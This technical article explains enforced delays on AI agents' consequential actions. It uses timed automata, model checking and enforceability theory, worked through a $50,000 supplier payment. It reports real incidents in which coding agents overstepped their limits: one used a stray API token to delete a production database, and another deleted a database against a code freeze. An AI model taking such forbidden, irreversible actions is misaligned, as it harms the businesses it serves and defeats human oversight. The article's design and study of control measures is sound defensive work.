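# Enforced delays before an AI agent's actions take effect: timed automata and the human review window

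## What an enforced delay on an agent's actions is for

An enforced delay is a minimum time between an AI system proposing an action and that action taking effect. Software outside the AI system imposes the delay so that a person has time to review the action and stop it if necessary. Interest in such delays has grown because AI systems now act on their own and can do in seconds what a person may need hours to check. A timed automaton can specify such a delay precisely. It is a model of the steps a system may take, with clocks that determine when it may take them.

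### Agents, tool calls and the commit point

A chatbot answers in text, and the reader decides what to do next. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools in sequence. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the public could use AI models only as chatbots a couple of years earlier, whereas current models write and run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications. The company adds that less human oversight gives an agent more room to misread what its user wants.

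The model in an AI agent produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a payment tool with an amount and an account number. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) call one run of the model, together with any tool calls it produces, a step. The steps repeat until the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call.

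An enforced delay is possible because the model never moves money or deletes a file directly. It sends a request that another program carries out, and that program can wait before acting.

Most tool calls do not need a delay. Reading a file, for example, changes nothing. A consequential action is a tool call whose effect is hard or impossible to undo. The usual examples are financial transactions, deletion of data, and messages to people outside the organisation, all listed in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS would let an agent read freely but require stricter approval for these actions.

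Every such action has a commit point, after which the system that performs it can no longer undo it by itself. An e-mail can be withdrawn while it is in the outbox, but not once it is in the recipient's inbox. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a human rejection as "powerless" if it comes after an e-mail has been delivered or a payment captured. A company can still ask for its money back, but that is a new action that depends on other people's cooperation. A delay therefore protects people only if it comes before the commit point.

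### Seconds against hours

Zhu and colleagues collected logs of about 357,000 steps from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median model time per step was 4.9 seconds, and the median tool time was 0.1 seconds. The averages were higher, at 11.5 and 16.8 seconds, because a few tool calls ran for minutes or hours. In a smaller test on business software, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, timed an agent built on GPT-5.5 at 3.75 seconds per step. In four hours, an agent would complete about 500 steps at the average pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, and 3,840 at the pace in the smaller test.

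The people in the same logs were far less regular. Half of their pauses before the next message lasted under 1.4 minutes, but one in ten lasted more than 20 minutes and one in a hundred more than 13.9 hours. The developers were reading, thinking, typing or away from their desks, in general with no dangerous action waiting for their verdict, so these pauses don't measure review time. Research programmers are also not representative of an accounts department. Still, an agent would have to slow down by a factor of several hundred for a person who checks in every few hours to keep up with it.

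An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, shows how much damage an agent can do in seconds. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume of cloud storage. It found an API token, a key that lets one program give commands to another, in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live customer database. Jer Crane, the founder, said the deletion took nine seconds. His customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database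 in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a smaller loss than the first reports did. Railway recovered the database after a serious outage. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists the backups among the deleted data, but Railway says they only looked unavailable in the user interface. The customer, however, could not have reversed the deletion, because Railway's API ran it immediately and offered no way to undo it.

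Abdelwahab's account offers a useful comparison because Railway already delayed some deletions. Anyone who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it, but the agent used the API, where the same deletion took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API so that an overeager agent cannot wipe out data "in a single round-trip", in the words of its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Had that delay been in place, Crane would have needed to notice the deletion within two days, which he did. The accountancy body ICAEW reports that he was monitoring the agent at the time but could not intervene. That detail is second-hand, and neither Railway nor Live Science mentions it, but nine seconds would have left him little time to react in any case.

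Crane had also configured the agent with explicit safety rules. The user in an earlier case, from July 2025, had done the same before a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent did this during a "code and action freeze" and against explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. In both cases the rule was text for the model to read, and the model broke it with its next tool call. A model can also break an instruction to wait, so the program that executes the call has to enforce the delay.

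### Veto windows and approval gates

Railway's 48-hour delay is an example of a veto window, in which the action goes ahead when the window ends unless someone has stopped it. The window postpones the destruction of the data, which is the commit point and the part of a deletion worth delaying. A customer's application may well still stop working as soon as its volume is queued for deletion.

The main alternative is an approval gate, where the action goes ahead only if someone approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it and returns the state of the run, which the developer's application can store for as long as the review takes. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the same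 run resumes where it stopped.

If no reviewer responds, a veto window lets the action proceed, while an approval gate either rejects it or leaves the agent stuck. AWS counts approval workflows with no timeout among the common mistakes because they can leave an agent stuck in this way.

An approval gate also sets no minimum time for review. A reviewer can release an action by clicking "approve" two seconds after the request arrives, even if they haven't read it. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals.

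Hence a further design, a minimum delay combined with approval. The action needs a yes, and it also needs the full window to pass. Someone who approves too fast can take it back, and a colleague who sees the request an hour later can still object. To compare the three, write D for the review window, the time between the proposal and the earliest moment the action may take effect. If the agent proposes an action at time p and a reviewer approves it at time a, then

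- a veto window releases the action at p + D, if nobody has objected;
- an approval gate releases it at a;
- the combined design releases it at whichever of p + D and a comes later, if nobody has objected by then.

The combined design is never faster than either of the others, and many companies want agents for their speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a figure from Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. The report argues that as agents take over more of the work, the steps people still hold become the bottleneck, and competition pushes companies to hand those over too. It covers AI research inside the leading laboratories, but an operations team asked to accept a four-hour wait would feel similar pressure. Companies would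 soon drop a delay on every tool call, but they might keep one on a few consequential calls.

### What a "rate limit" can mean

People who want to slow an agent down often ask for a rate limit, and the phrase covers rules that do quite different jobs.

A minimum delay, such as Railway's 48 hours, prevents something from happening before a given time has passed. A deadline requires something to happen before a given time has passed. The "defined time window" in which AWS recommends that reviewers decide is a deadline for the reviewer, even though it sounds much like Railway's delay. A cap limits how many actions may pass in a given period, for instance five payments to new payees per day.

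Confusing a cap, a minimum delay and a reviewer's deadline can lose a company a lot of money. Suppose a company caps payments at five a day to give itself time for review. The first five still leave immediately, and at $50,000 each, $250,000 is gone before anyone opens the queue. Now suppose it sets a four-hour minimum delay and no cap. An agent that proposes a payment every five seconds can queue 720 in an hour. Each waits four hours, but then they all come due within the same hour, when the reviewer has had time to read perhaps a few dozen. A deadline for the reviewer wouldn't hold back any of these payments, because it only sets when an answer is due. The company still has to choose an expiry rule, which determines what happens to a payment if the window ends without an answer.

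### The $50,000 payment

We can test all of this on one case, a company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At 10:00 the agent proposes sending $50,000 to a payee the company has never paid before. The invoice may be genuine, the agent may have misread it, or a fraudster may have written it to deceive the agent. The commit point is when the bank sends the money on.

The company has set D at four hours, so under a rule with a minimum delay the payment cannot leave before 14:00. A gate, the component that holds a proposed action and releases or cancels it, keeps the payment in the meantime and notifies a reviewer. The reviewer can approve the payment, veto it, which cancels it, or freeze it, which keeps it on hold past 14:00 while they ring the supplier and find out more. What happens then depends on the design:

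| The reviewer... | Veto window | Approval gate | Minimum delay with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| never answers | money leaves at 14:00 | money stays | money stays |
| approves at 10:02 | money leaves at 14:00 | money leaves at 10:02 | money leaves at 14:00 |
| approves at 10:02, then vetoes at 11:30 | money stays | veto comes too late | money stays |
| first looks at 16:00, and vetoes | veto comes too late | money stays | money stays |

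Only the third row gives a reason to add a delay to an approval. The first and last rows show why a delay alone is not enough. In both, the payment waited four hours, as the rule required, and then went out without anyone having looked at it.

The four hours protect the company only if the money stays where it is until 14:00, whatever the agent does in the hundreds or thousands of steps it can take before then. A person also has to check the payment in that time, closely enough to notice if something is wrong. Whether a system can force the delay is a separate question from whether it can force a review within the delay, though a phrase like "four-hour review window" makes the review sound like part of the window.

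## The timed automaton of an agent that must wait

In *A theory of timed automata*, Alur and Dill (1994) developed the timed automaton for systems that can fail by taking the right step at the wrong time, such as the controls of airplanes and toasters. A company can also write a rule that a $50,000 payment must wait four hours as a timed automaton. A program can then examine every sequence of events the rule permits, including those nobody at the company thought of.

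### The definition

An ordinary finite automaton has a finite set of locations, which are the situations a system can be in, and a finite set of edges, which are the steps between them. Each edge is labeled with an event. Alur and Dill added clocks. A clock starts at zero and increases with time, and an edge can reset it to zero, so it measures the time since its last reset. An edge can also have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes the edge.

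Most tools today use a version that also has invariants. An invariant is a condition on a location, and the automaton may stay in that location only while the condition holds. Alur's survey *Timed Automata* defines this version as a tuple ⟨L, L₀, Σ, X, I, E⟩, where

- L is a finite set of locations, and L₀ contains those in which the automaton may start;
- Σ is a finite set of events;
- X is a finite set of clocks;
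- I gives each location its invariant;
- E is a set of edges ⟨s, a, φ, λ, s′⟩, each of which leads from location s to location s′ on event a, has the guard φ, and resets the clocks in λ.

Guards and invariants may compare a clock with a constant, as in x ≥ 4, and may join several such comparisons with "and". They may do little else, because if a guard could compare one clock with twice another, as in x = 2y, no algorithm could decide for every automaton whether it ever reaches a given location.

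A state of the automaton is a pair (s, ν), where s is the current location and ν lists the readings of all the clocks. The state can change in two ways:

- **Delay.** Some time δ passes. The location stays the same and every clock grows by δ, provided the location's invariant holds throughout.
- **Jump.** The automaton takes an edge whose guard holds. The jump itself takes no time. The clocks in λ go to zero, the others keep their readings, and the new readings must satisfy the invariant of the new location.

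All clocks advance at the same rate. Alur and Dill call them "fictitious clocks" because they are used to state time limits, not to represent the physical clocks of different machines, which can drift apart.

### The payment as an automaton

The automaton for the $50,000 payment has five locations. It starts in Idle, moves to Pending when the agent proposes the payment, and ends in Committed if the money goes out or in Cancelled if a reviewer vetoes it. Frozen holds the payment while the reviewer makes enquiries. One clock, x, counts hours, and for now no location has an invariant.

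| From | Event | Guard | Resets | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | propose | none | x | Pending |
| Pending | commit | x ≥ 4 | none | Committed |
| Pending | veto | none | none | Cancelled |
| Pending | freeze | none | none | Frozen |
| Frozen | unfreeze | none | x | Pending |
| Frozen | veto | none | none | Cancelled |

Since the commit edge doesn't require approval, this automaton describes a veto window. Resetting a clock on one event and setting a lower bound on it for a later event is a standard way to write a minimum delay. Renard, Falcone and colleagues use this pattern in *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* for a shared storage device, where nobody may write until two time units after the last release of the lock.

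The reset on unfreeze is easy to leave out, but it gives the payment a new four-hour wait. A clock in a timed automaton cannot pause, so x keeps growing while the payment is in Frozen. Without the reset, if a reviewer froze the payment at 11:00 and unfroze it at 15:00, it would return to Pending with x = 5 and could leave immediately.

Take a run that starts at 09:00. The agent proposes the payment at 10:00, a reviewer freezes it at 11:30 and unfreezes it at 12:15, and the payment goes out at 16:15. Written as states, with delays in hours, the run is

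(Idle, 0) → *1 hour* → (Idle, 1) → *propose* → (Pending, 0) → *1.5 hours* → (Pending, 1.5) → *freeze* → (Frozen, 1.5) → *0.75 hours* → (Frozen, 2.25) → *unfreeze* → (Pending, 0) → *4 hours* → (Pending, 4) → *commit* → (Committed, 4).

Every step obeys the rules, so the automaton allows this run. It does not allow a run that is the same up to 12:15 but commits at 14:00. At that point, four hours have passed since the proposal but only 1.75 since the unfreezing, so the state is (Pending, 1.75). The guard x ≥ 4 fails, and the automaton has no other commit edge.

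### One clock for each pending payment

The table covers a single payment. Suppose the agent proposes payment A at 10:00 and payment B at 12:00, and the two share the clock x. If every proposal resets x, B's proposal restarts A's wait, and A cannot leave before 16:00. An agent that proposed something every three hours would delay A forever. If x resets only when nothing else is pending, it already reads two hours when the agent proposes B, so B can leave at 14:00, two hours after its proposal.

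Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *UPPAAi*, found the same fault in a model of a conveyor belt. They had connected Anthropic's model Claude to UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which explores every run of a model. One of their models was of a toy sorting machine that must push black boxes off the belt. A sensor resets a timer when it detects a black box, and a piston fires when the timer reads 75. Boxes can follow each other at intervals of 10, so a second black box could reset the timer before the first reached the piston, and the first would stay on the belt. Using a separate timer for each black box fixed the fault, but it returned when there were only four timers for five black boxes.

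Alur and Dill give concurrent delays as a reason for having several clocks, but the set of clocks is finite and someone has to fix its size in advance. Claude argued that the belt could hold at most eight boxes, though the model checker had not proved it. The number of payments an agent has pending has no such limit unless someone sets a cap.

For the four-hour rule, checking one payment is enough. Tools model several payments as a product, a combined automaton whose location lists the location of each payment's automaton. If the payments share no events or clocks, each automaton still follows its own edges and guards, so a payment that cannot leave early by itself cannot leave early in the product either. Only rules about several payments at once, such as a cap on how many may pass, require checking them together.

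### How a program can check continuous time

The clock x passes through infinitely many values between 10:00 and 14:00, so a program cannot go through the states one by one. Rounding to whole minutes would make the number of states finite. Alur and Dill preferred to keep time continuous, because rounding fixes in advance the smallest gap between events that the model can represent.

Their solution rests on the fact that most differences between clock readings have no consequences. In the payment automaton, x = 2.3 and x = 2.7 permit the same events now and the same sequences of events later. Beyond 4, no guard depends on the exact reading at all. Alur and Dill therefore group readings into regions. Two sets of readings belong to the same region if

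- each clock has the same whole-number part in both, or in both exceeds the largest constant that any guard or invariant compares it with;
- the fractional parts of the clocks that have not exceeded that constant come in the same order;
- the same clocks among these stand exactly at a whole number.

The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach its next whole number first, and so which guard will become true first. With one clock and a largest constant of 4, there are ten regions: the five whole values from 0 to 4, the four gaps between them, and everything above 4. Five locations and ten regions give 50 combinations, which a program can search.

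More clocks make the search much larger. Two payments with a clock each give 132 regions. In general, k clocks with largest constants c₁ to cₖ have at most

k! · 2ᵏ · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2cₖ + 2)

regions. For ten pending payments that bound is about 3.7 × 10¹⁹. The unit matters as well. Guards need whole-number constants for this construction, so a single guard of one minute anywhere in the model turns 4 hours into 240 minutes, and one clock then has 482 regions instead of ten. Alur and Dill proved that the underlying problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

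In practice tools work with zones, which merge many regions into one. A zone is a set of clock readings that a few bounds describe, either on single clocks or on the difference between two. To find what an edge can lead to, the checker starts from a zone φ in location s and computes

(((φ ∧ I(s))⇑) ∧ I(s) ∧ ψ)[λ := 0],

where ψ is the edge's guard, λ the clocks it resets, and ⇑ means "let any amount of time pass". Without invariants, I(s) drops out, and the payment automaton is small enough to do by hand.

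The automaton starts in Idle with x = 0. Time can pass there, so x ≥ 0 before the propose edge. That edge has no guard and resets x, so the automaton enters Pending with x = 0. Time can pass again, giving x ≥ 0, but the guard on the commit edge restricts this to x ≥ 4. The commit edge doesn't reset x, so the automaton enters Committed with x ≥ 4.

Of the remaining edges, a freeze leads to Frozen with x ≥ 0, and a veto from either location leads to Cancelled with x ≥ 0. An unfreeze leads back to Pending with x = 0, which is already on the list. Five zones therefore cover every state the automaton can reach. In their tutorial *Timed Automata*, Bengtsson and Yi report a similar saving for a lamp with a dimmer, which has 8 zone states compared with more than 50 region states.

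With two payments, the bounds on differences between clocks become necessary. If the agent proposes A and later B, B's clock can never exceed A's, so the zone becomes x_A ≥ x_B ≥ 0. A checker that kept only the separate bounds x_A ≥ 0 and x_B ≥ 0 would allow an impossible state in which B is due and A, the older payment, is not. Tools store these bounds in a table called a difference-bound matrix, which has a row and a column for each clock and an extra row and column for the constant zero.

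Zones don't remove the worst case, so checking a large model can still take too long. When Dolog and colleagues scaled their belt up to five black boxes, the check ran out of time. Claude then rewrote the model so that the boxes were interchangeable, which let UPPAAL skip states that differed only in which box was which. The check then finished in three seconds, with 20,160 states.

### Two queries about the payment

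UPPAAL takes questions in a short notation. According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, `A[] p` is true if every reachable state satisfies p, and `E<> p` is true if at least one does. The company's first question is whether the payment can ever leave early. With `Pay` as the name of the automaton, it reads

`A[] Pay.Committed imply Pay.x >= 4`

The rule holds. The only zone with the location Committed is x ≥ 4, and x counts from the proposal or from a later unfreezing, so at least four hours must have passed since the proposal. The agent cannot change this within the model, because the model has no other edge into Committed.

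The second question is whether the payment can leave without any person having done anything. A query can't refer to past events, so the model needs a variable, `human`, which starts as false and which the veto, freeze and unfreeze edges set to true. The query is then

`E<> Pay.Committed and not human`

It is also true. UPPAAL can produce a witness run in which the agent proposes the payment, four hours pass, and the payment commits. This is the run in the first row of the earlier table, where the reviewer never answers.

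So the same automaton guarantees the delay and permits a payment that nobody has looked at. Changing the guard from x ≥ 4 to x ≥ 400 alters neither result, because the commit edge depends on a clock, which advances whether or not anyone is at work. The guard allows time for review, but nothing in the automaton ensures that a review takes place.

Requiring approval does change the second answer. If the model has an approve event that sets both `human` and a variable `approved`, and the commit edge also requires `approved`, the payment can no longer go out without a response. But the automaton records only that the event occurred, not whether anyone read the invoice first.

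A true answer to the first query can also be misleading. The query would be true if the modeller had forgotten the commit edge, since a location that the automaton never reaches satisfies any condition. It would also be true if the modeller had meant x to count minutes, in which case the payment waits four minutes. The query `E<> Pay.Committed` catches the missing edge. For the shortest wait, UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* provides `inf{Pay.Committed}: Pay.x`. This returns the lower bound of the clock in that location, here 4, but someone still has to know the unit. Dolog and colleagues recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken copy of the model. For the payment, that means lowering the guard to x ≥ 3 and checking that the first query turns false. They also warn that "verifying a model is not verifying the real system", which matters here because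 a real agent may find a route to the bank that the table of edges leaves out.

### Guards permit, invariants force

The automaton also permits runs in which the payment never leaves. The guard becomes true at 14:00, but the automaton may stay in Pending until 15:00 or indefinitely. As Bengtsson and Yi explain, a guard can enable an edge but can't force the automaton to take it. Alur and Dill's original automata had no invariants and excluded such runs by accepting only those that pass through certain locations infinitely often. Invariants came later, as a more direct way to force progress.

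The modeller gives Pending the invariant x ≤ 4 so that the payment leaves at 14:00 unless someone stops it. The invariant sets a deadline because no more time may pass in Pending once x reaches 4, so the automaton must take an edge. The commit edge opens at that same moment, when the minimum delay set by its guard ends.

At exactly 14:00 the veto and freeze edges are open too, and the model does not determine whether a veto or freeze at that moment comes before the payment. A guard of x < 4 on both edges would settle it in favour of the payment. Random simulation would hardly ever hit such a moment, but a model checker covers it along with all the others. Fischer's protocol combines a shared variable with time limits so that only one program at a time can use a resource. When Dolog and colleagues changed one "greater than" in it to "greater than or equal to", UPPAAL found the resulting collision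 in 0.007 seconds.

The same protocol shows how the effect of a guard differs from that of an invariant. Claude predicted that removing one of the protocol's invariants would let two programs in at once, but a check in UPPAAL showed that exclusion still held because the guard on the edge remained. The protocol no longer guaranteed progress, however, since a program could now wait until its guard had closed and then be stuck.

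The guards also allow a reviewer to freeze the payment at 11:30, unfreeze it, and freeze it again without end, while the time stays at 11:30. Nothing in the table forbids this, because jumps take no time. Runs with infinitely many actions in a finite time are called Zeno runs. Alur and Dill exclude them by considering only runs in which time grows without bound. Modelling tools may not exclude them, and Gómez and Bowman warn in *Efficient Detection of Zeno Runs in Timed Automata* that few model checkers provide a way to deal with them.

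This run doesn't affect either of the two payment queries, since time can also pass normally, but it would affect a progress query, such as whether every proposed payment is eventually committed or cancelled. The endless freezing at 11:30 would count as a counterexample, even though no person could carry it out. This can be fixed by making every loop take some time. If the freeze edge resets x and the unfreeze edge requires x ≥ 1 minute, only finitely many freezes fit into an hour. The query would still have a realistic counterexample, in which a reviewer freezes the payment again every three hours.

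### How a model can "prove" review by stopping time

Now suppose the company wants more than the delay. It wants a person to look at every payment within four hours, and it wants a proof. The modeller adds a location, Reviewed, and an edge from Pending to it for the event review, which also sets `human` to true. The commit edge now starts from Reviewed, so the only ways out of Pending are review, veto and freeze, all of which need a person. UPPAAL has a notation for the desired property:

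`Pay.Pending --> human`

The query means that whenever the payment is in Pending, `human` will eventually be true. Without an invariant the query fails, because the automaton may stay in Pending forever. So the modeller adds the invariant x ≤ 4 to Pending to express the four-hour limit, and the query then holds.

The proof is correct for the model but useless to the company. The automaton can't let time pass beyond x = 4 in Pending, and it can leave Pending only through a human event, so the human event must occur. In effect, the model stops the clock at 14:00 until someone reviews the payment, which no deployment can do. If the reviewer is asleep at 14:00, the payment will still be pending at 14:01, a state that does not exist in the model.

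UPPAAL's documentation uses the same construction in an example where an invariant on a location called Fault forces the automaton to move on to Recover. This is reasonable if Recover is a routine that the machine itself starts, but the notation would be the same if the move depended on a person's decision.

Routine checks may also miss the error. Alur asks that some edge out of a location be enabled whenever its invariant expires, and this model passes because the review edge is always enabled. The error appears once the reviewer is also modeled as an automaton and the human events are shared, so that they occur only if both automata take part. Suppose the reviewer can leave the desk at any time and stays away for at least 16 hours. If the reviewer leaves at 13:00, then at 14:00 the invariant forbids any further delay, but every edge out of Pending needs the absent reviewer. The query `A[]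 not deadlock` fails in this state, which exposes the error.

A timelock is a state from which time cannot advance past some point. *How to stop time stopping (preliminary version)* (Bowman, Gomez and Su, 2004) points out that one faulty part can stop the whole system, because all clocks advance together or not at all. A timelock in one payment would freeze every other payment in the model, along with the reviewer's absence. It would also corrupt the results of queries unrelated to review. If the model can't get past 14:00, a payment that would wrongly leave at 15:00 never leaves, and the checker reports no error. *How to stop time stopping* (Bowman and Gomez, 2006) therefore warns that the verification of most properties, including safety, is correct only for models without timelocks.

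They also discuss Stavros Tripakis's test for the timelocks that Zeno runs cause. An automaton passes if each of its loops both resets some clock and requires that clock to reach a minimum value, as the one-minute freeze does. If every automaton in a system passes, the whole system is free of this kind of timelock. The test would not catch the sleeping reviewer, because that case involves no loop.

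The repair is to add an exit from Pending that software can take by itself. At x = 4, the automaton could either cancel the payment or send it. This exit is a timeout, and even a simple timeout takes some care to model. *Modelling Timeouts without Timelocks* (Bowman, 1999) treats it as a problem of its own. With the exit in place, time can always advance. `Pay.Pending --> human` is false again, correctly, because the timeout can fire without a person acting. The strongest guarantee is that within four hours either a person acts or the timeout fires.

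The modeller can avoid the error from the outset by treating the reviewer as an opponent, in the sense that the software can't choose the reviewer's moves, one of which is to do nothing. UPPAAL has queries, beginning with `control:`, for finding a strategy that keeps a property true "no matter what the opponent/environment chooses to do" (UPPAAL, *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*). The software can still guarantee that no payment leaves within four hours or without approval, because it only has to hold the payment back, but it has no strategy that guarantees a review.

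## Which timing rules an enforcer can guarantee

A model checker needs a complete list of the steps a system can take. The company can write one for its payment rule but not for its agent, whose next tool call depends on a language model and the text it has just read. An enforcer is a program that receives events one by one as they happen and blocks or delays those that would break a rule. It treats the agent as a black box and doesn't need a list of its possible steps, so its guarantees hold for any agent, including one that a fraudster has deceived. However, an enforcer can guarantee only some timing rules, and a rule it can't guarantee may look almost the same as one it can.

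### Why blocking can only enforce safety properties

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied programs that monitor another program's steps and terminate it if it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor works under three restrictions:

- It observes a single execution, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on what the program would have done in other circumstances.
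- It has no information about the program's next steps. If the steps so far break the rule, the monitor must stop the program even if a later step would have made up for it, because that step may never come.
- It must reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps.

Schneider showed that any rule a monitor can enforce under these restrictions is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every execution that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. "No payment leaves within four hours of its proposal" is a safety property because nothing that happens after an early payment can undo the violation. "Someone eventually reviews every payment" is not, because however long a payment has gone unreviewed, someone may still review it later.

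In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. After the payment, a monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop acting.

To enforce a safety property, the monitor runs an automaton alongside the program and checks each step against it before the program takes that step. If the automaton has an edge for the step, the program may proceed. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program. Several monitors can run side by side to enforce all of their rules. This assumes that every relevant step passes through the monitor (complete mediation) and that the program can't tamper with the monitor.

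Work on AI agents uses the same framework. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for agents' tool calls that treats both the agent and the text steering it as untrusted. The paper takes Schneider's result as the limit on what such a monitor can enforce. The gate in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) checks each tool call before it runs and can refuse a call without ending the agent's run. Refusing a call is more convenient than ending the run, but Schneider found that letting a monitor refuse a step instead of terminating the program does not increase the range of rules it can enforce.

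Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because a wait that has exceeded the limit can't become shorter. But a monitor can't enforce it, because "the passage of time cannot be stopped". If the limit is a number of execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

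The company could make the same substitution, replacing "A person reviews the payment within four hours" with "The agent takes at most 500 further steps before a person reviews the payment." An enforcer can guarantee the second rule by blocking step 501, because the rule depends on the agent rather than on time. At the average pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, 500 steps take about four hours. But if the reviewer is away until Monday, the agent stops after 500 steps and waits, and the rule holds all weekend without anyone reviewing the payment.

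### Blocking a login, but not a clock tick

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), explained exactly which safety properties are enforceable. They divided events into controllable ones, which the enforcer can block, and ones that are only observable. A clock tick is only observable. They compared two rules:

- **The login rule.** After a failure, there must be no login for at least 3 time units.
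- **The delivery rule.** Every request must lead to a delivery within 3 time units, unless the system stops first.

The enforcer receives a tick at the end of each time unit. Ticks and failures are only observable, while logins, requests and deliveries are controllable. Basin and colleagues consider only executions with infinitely many ticks. This excludes the flaw in the faulty payment model, where a review seemed guaranteed only because time stopped at 14:00.

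In their definition, a rule is enforceable if some program can check each new event against the events so far, always reach a verdict, and meet these conditions:

- it accepts the execution in which nothing has happened yet;
- it accepts every event that is only observable, as long as the enforcer has not already stopped the system;
- it lets through exactly those executions that keep the rule.

To enforce a rule exactly, an enforcer must be sound, meaning it lets no violation through, and transparent, meaning it doesn't interfere with an execution that follows the rule.

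The login rule is enforceable. The program counts the ticks since the last failure and rejects every login until it has counted four. Three are not enough, because the first may come immediately after the failure, in which case the third comes barely more than two time units after the failure. If the payment's enforcer received a tick every minute, it would likewise need 241 ticks to guarantee that four hours had passed.

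The delivery rule is not enforceable. Suppose a program could enforce it, and consider a request followed by three ticks. A delivery could still arrive in time, so the rule is intact and the program must accept this sequence. It must also accept a fourth tick, because it can observe ticks but not prevent them. But a request followed by four ticks without a delivery breaks the rule, so the program has let a violation through, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces the rule.

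An enforcer could avoid the problem by refusing every request, since requests are controllable. It would be sound, because the delivery rule would never fail, but not transparent, because it would also block requests that would have led to a delivery on time.

Both rules are safety properties, because each violation happens at a definite moment. The difference is the event that completes the violation. For the login rule it is a login, which the enforcer can block, and for the delivery rule it is a tick. Basin and colleagues proved that this difference is decisive. A rule is enforceable if and only if

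- every violation is already final at some controllable event;
- a program can decide whether a finite sequence of events is the beginning of some permitted execution;
- the empty execution keeps the rule.

A computer can apply this test to rules written as finite automata. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like verifying timed automata. In the simplest case, where each event leads to only one next state, the computer looks for a permitted state from which an observable event leads to a violation.

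*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, a tool that enforces rules inside the Linux kernel and does a related check before it enforces anything. Some kernel hooks run a program before an operation, when the program can still block it, while others run one only afterwards. BPFence's compiler rejects a policy that tries to block an event attached to the later kind of hook, so an operator learns of the mistake before relying on the policy.

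### The same test for the payment

For the $50,000 payment, the commit is controllable as long as the gate holds the payment. Ticks are only observable, and so are the reviewer's decisions, which the enforcer can record but not prevent. The test then gives these results for an enforcer that can only block events:

| Rule | What completes a violation | Enforceable by blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| No commit within D of the proposal | a commit | yes |
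| A person reviews the payment within D | a tick | no |
| No commit without a recorded approval | a commit | yes |
| A person eventually reviews the payment | no single event | no |

The rule "No commit within D of the proposal" has the same form as the login rule, with the proposal in place of the failure and the commit in place of the login. The enforcer blocks the commit until it has counted enough ticks. This works whatever the agent does, with or without a reviewer, provided that the ticks are accurate and the payment has no other route to the bank.

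"A person reviews the payment within D" has the same form as the delivery rule. If nobody has reviewed the payment by 13:59, the rule is not yet broken because a minute remains. Once the four hours run out without a review, the rule is broken, even if the enforcer protects the money by continuing to block the commit.

A monitor can at least detect the missed review. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) examines when a monitor can reach a verdict that later events can't overturn. It never can for the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", because a late grant may still arrive, or a new request may go unanswered. If the grant must come within five time units, a missed grant is final, and the paper's general criterion implies that a monitor can detect every such violation. The company can therefore have an alarm at 14:00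 for every payment that nobody has reviewed.

"No commit without a recorded approval" is enforceable because the enforcer only has to block commits until an approval arrives. If the invoice is genuine and the reviewer never answers, the supplier is never paid, but the enforcer has still worked correctly. As with Schneider's seller, an execution in which nothing more happens does not break the rule.

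Sometimes the company can replace an unenforceable rule about people with an enforceable rule about commits. Suppose it wants to stop reviewers from approving payments within seconds. It can't enforce a rule that no reviewer approves a payment in the first ten minutes, because the reviewer decides when to click. It can instead enforce a rule that no payment commits based on an approval given in those ten minutes. Early approvals then don't count, though a reviewer could still wait ten minutes and approve without reading.

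### Holding an event and releasing it later

If the agent tried to send the payment at 10:01, an enforcer that terminates the system would end the agent's run, even though the company only wanted the payment to wait. Renard and colleagues report that Srinivas Pinisetty, Yliès Falcone and others proposed an enforcer in 2012 that instead stores an event that comes too early and releases it when the rule allows. At first it handled only a limited class of timed rules, but the group later extended it to any rule that a timed automaton can express.

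Renard and colleagues added events that the enforcer cannot block or delay. Their enforcer passes such an event on immediately and then recalculates when it can release the events it has stored. It keeps the stored events in their original order and releases as many as it can, as early as it can.

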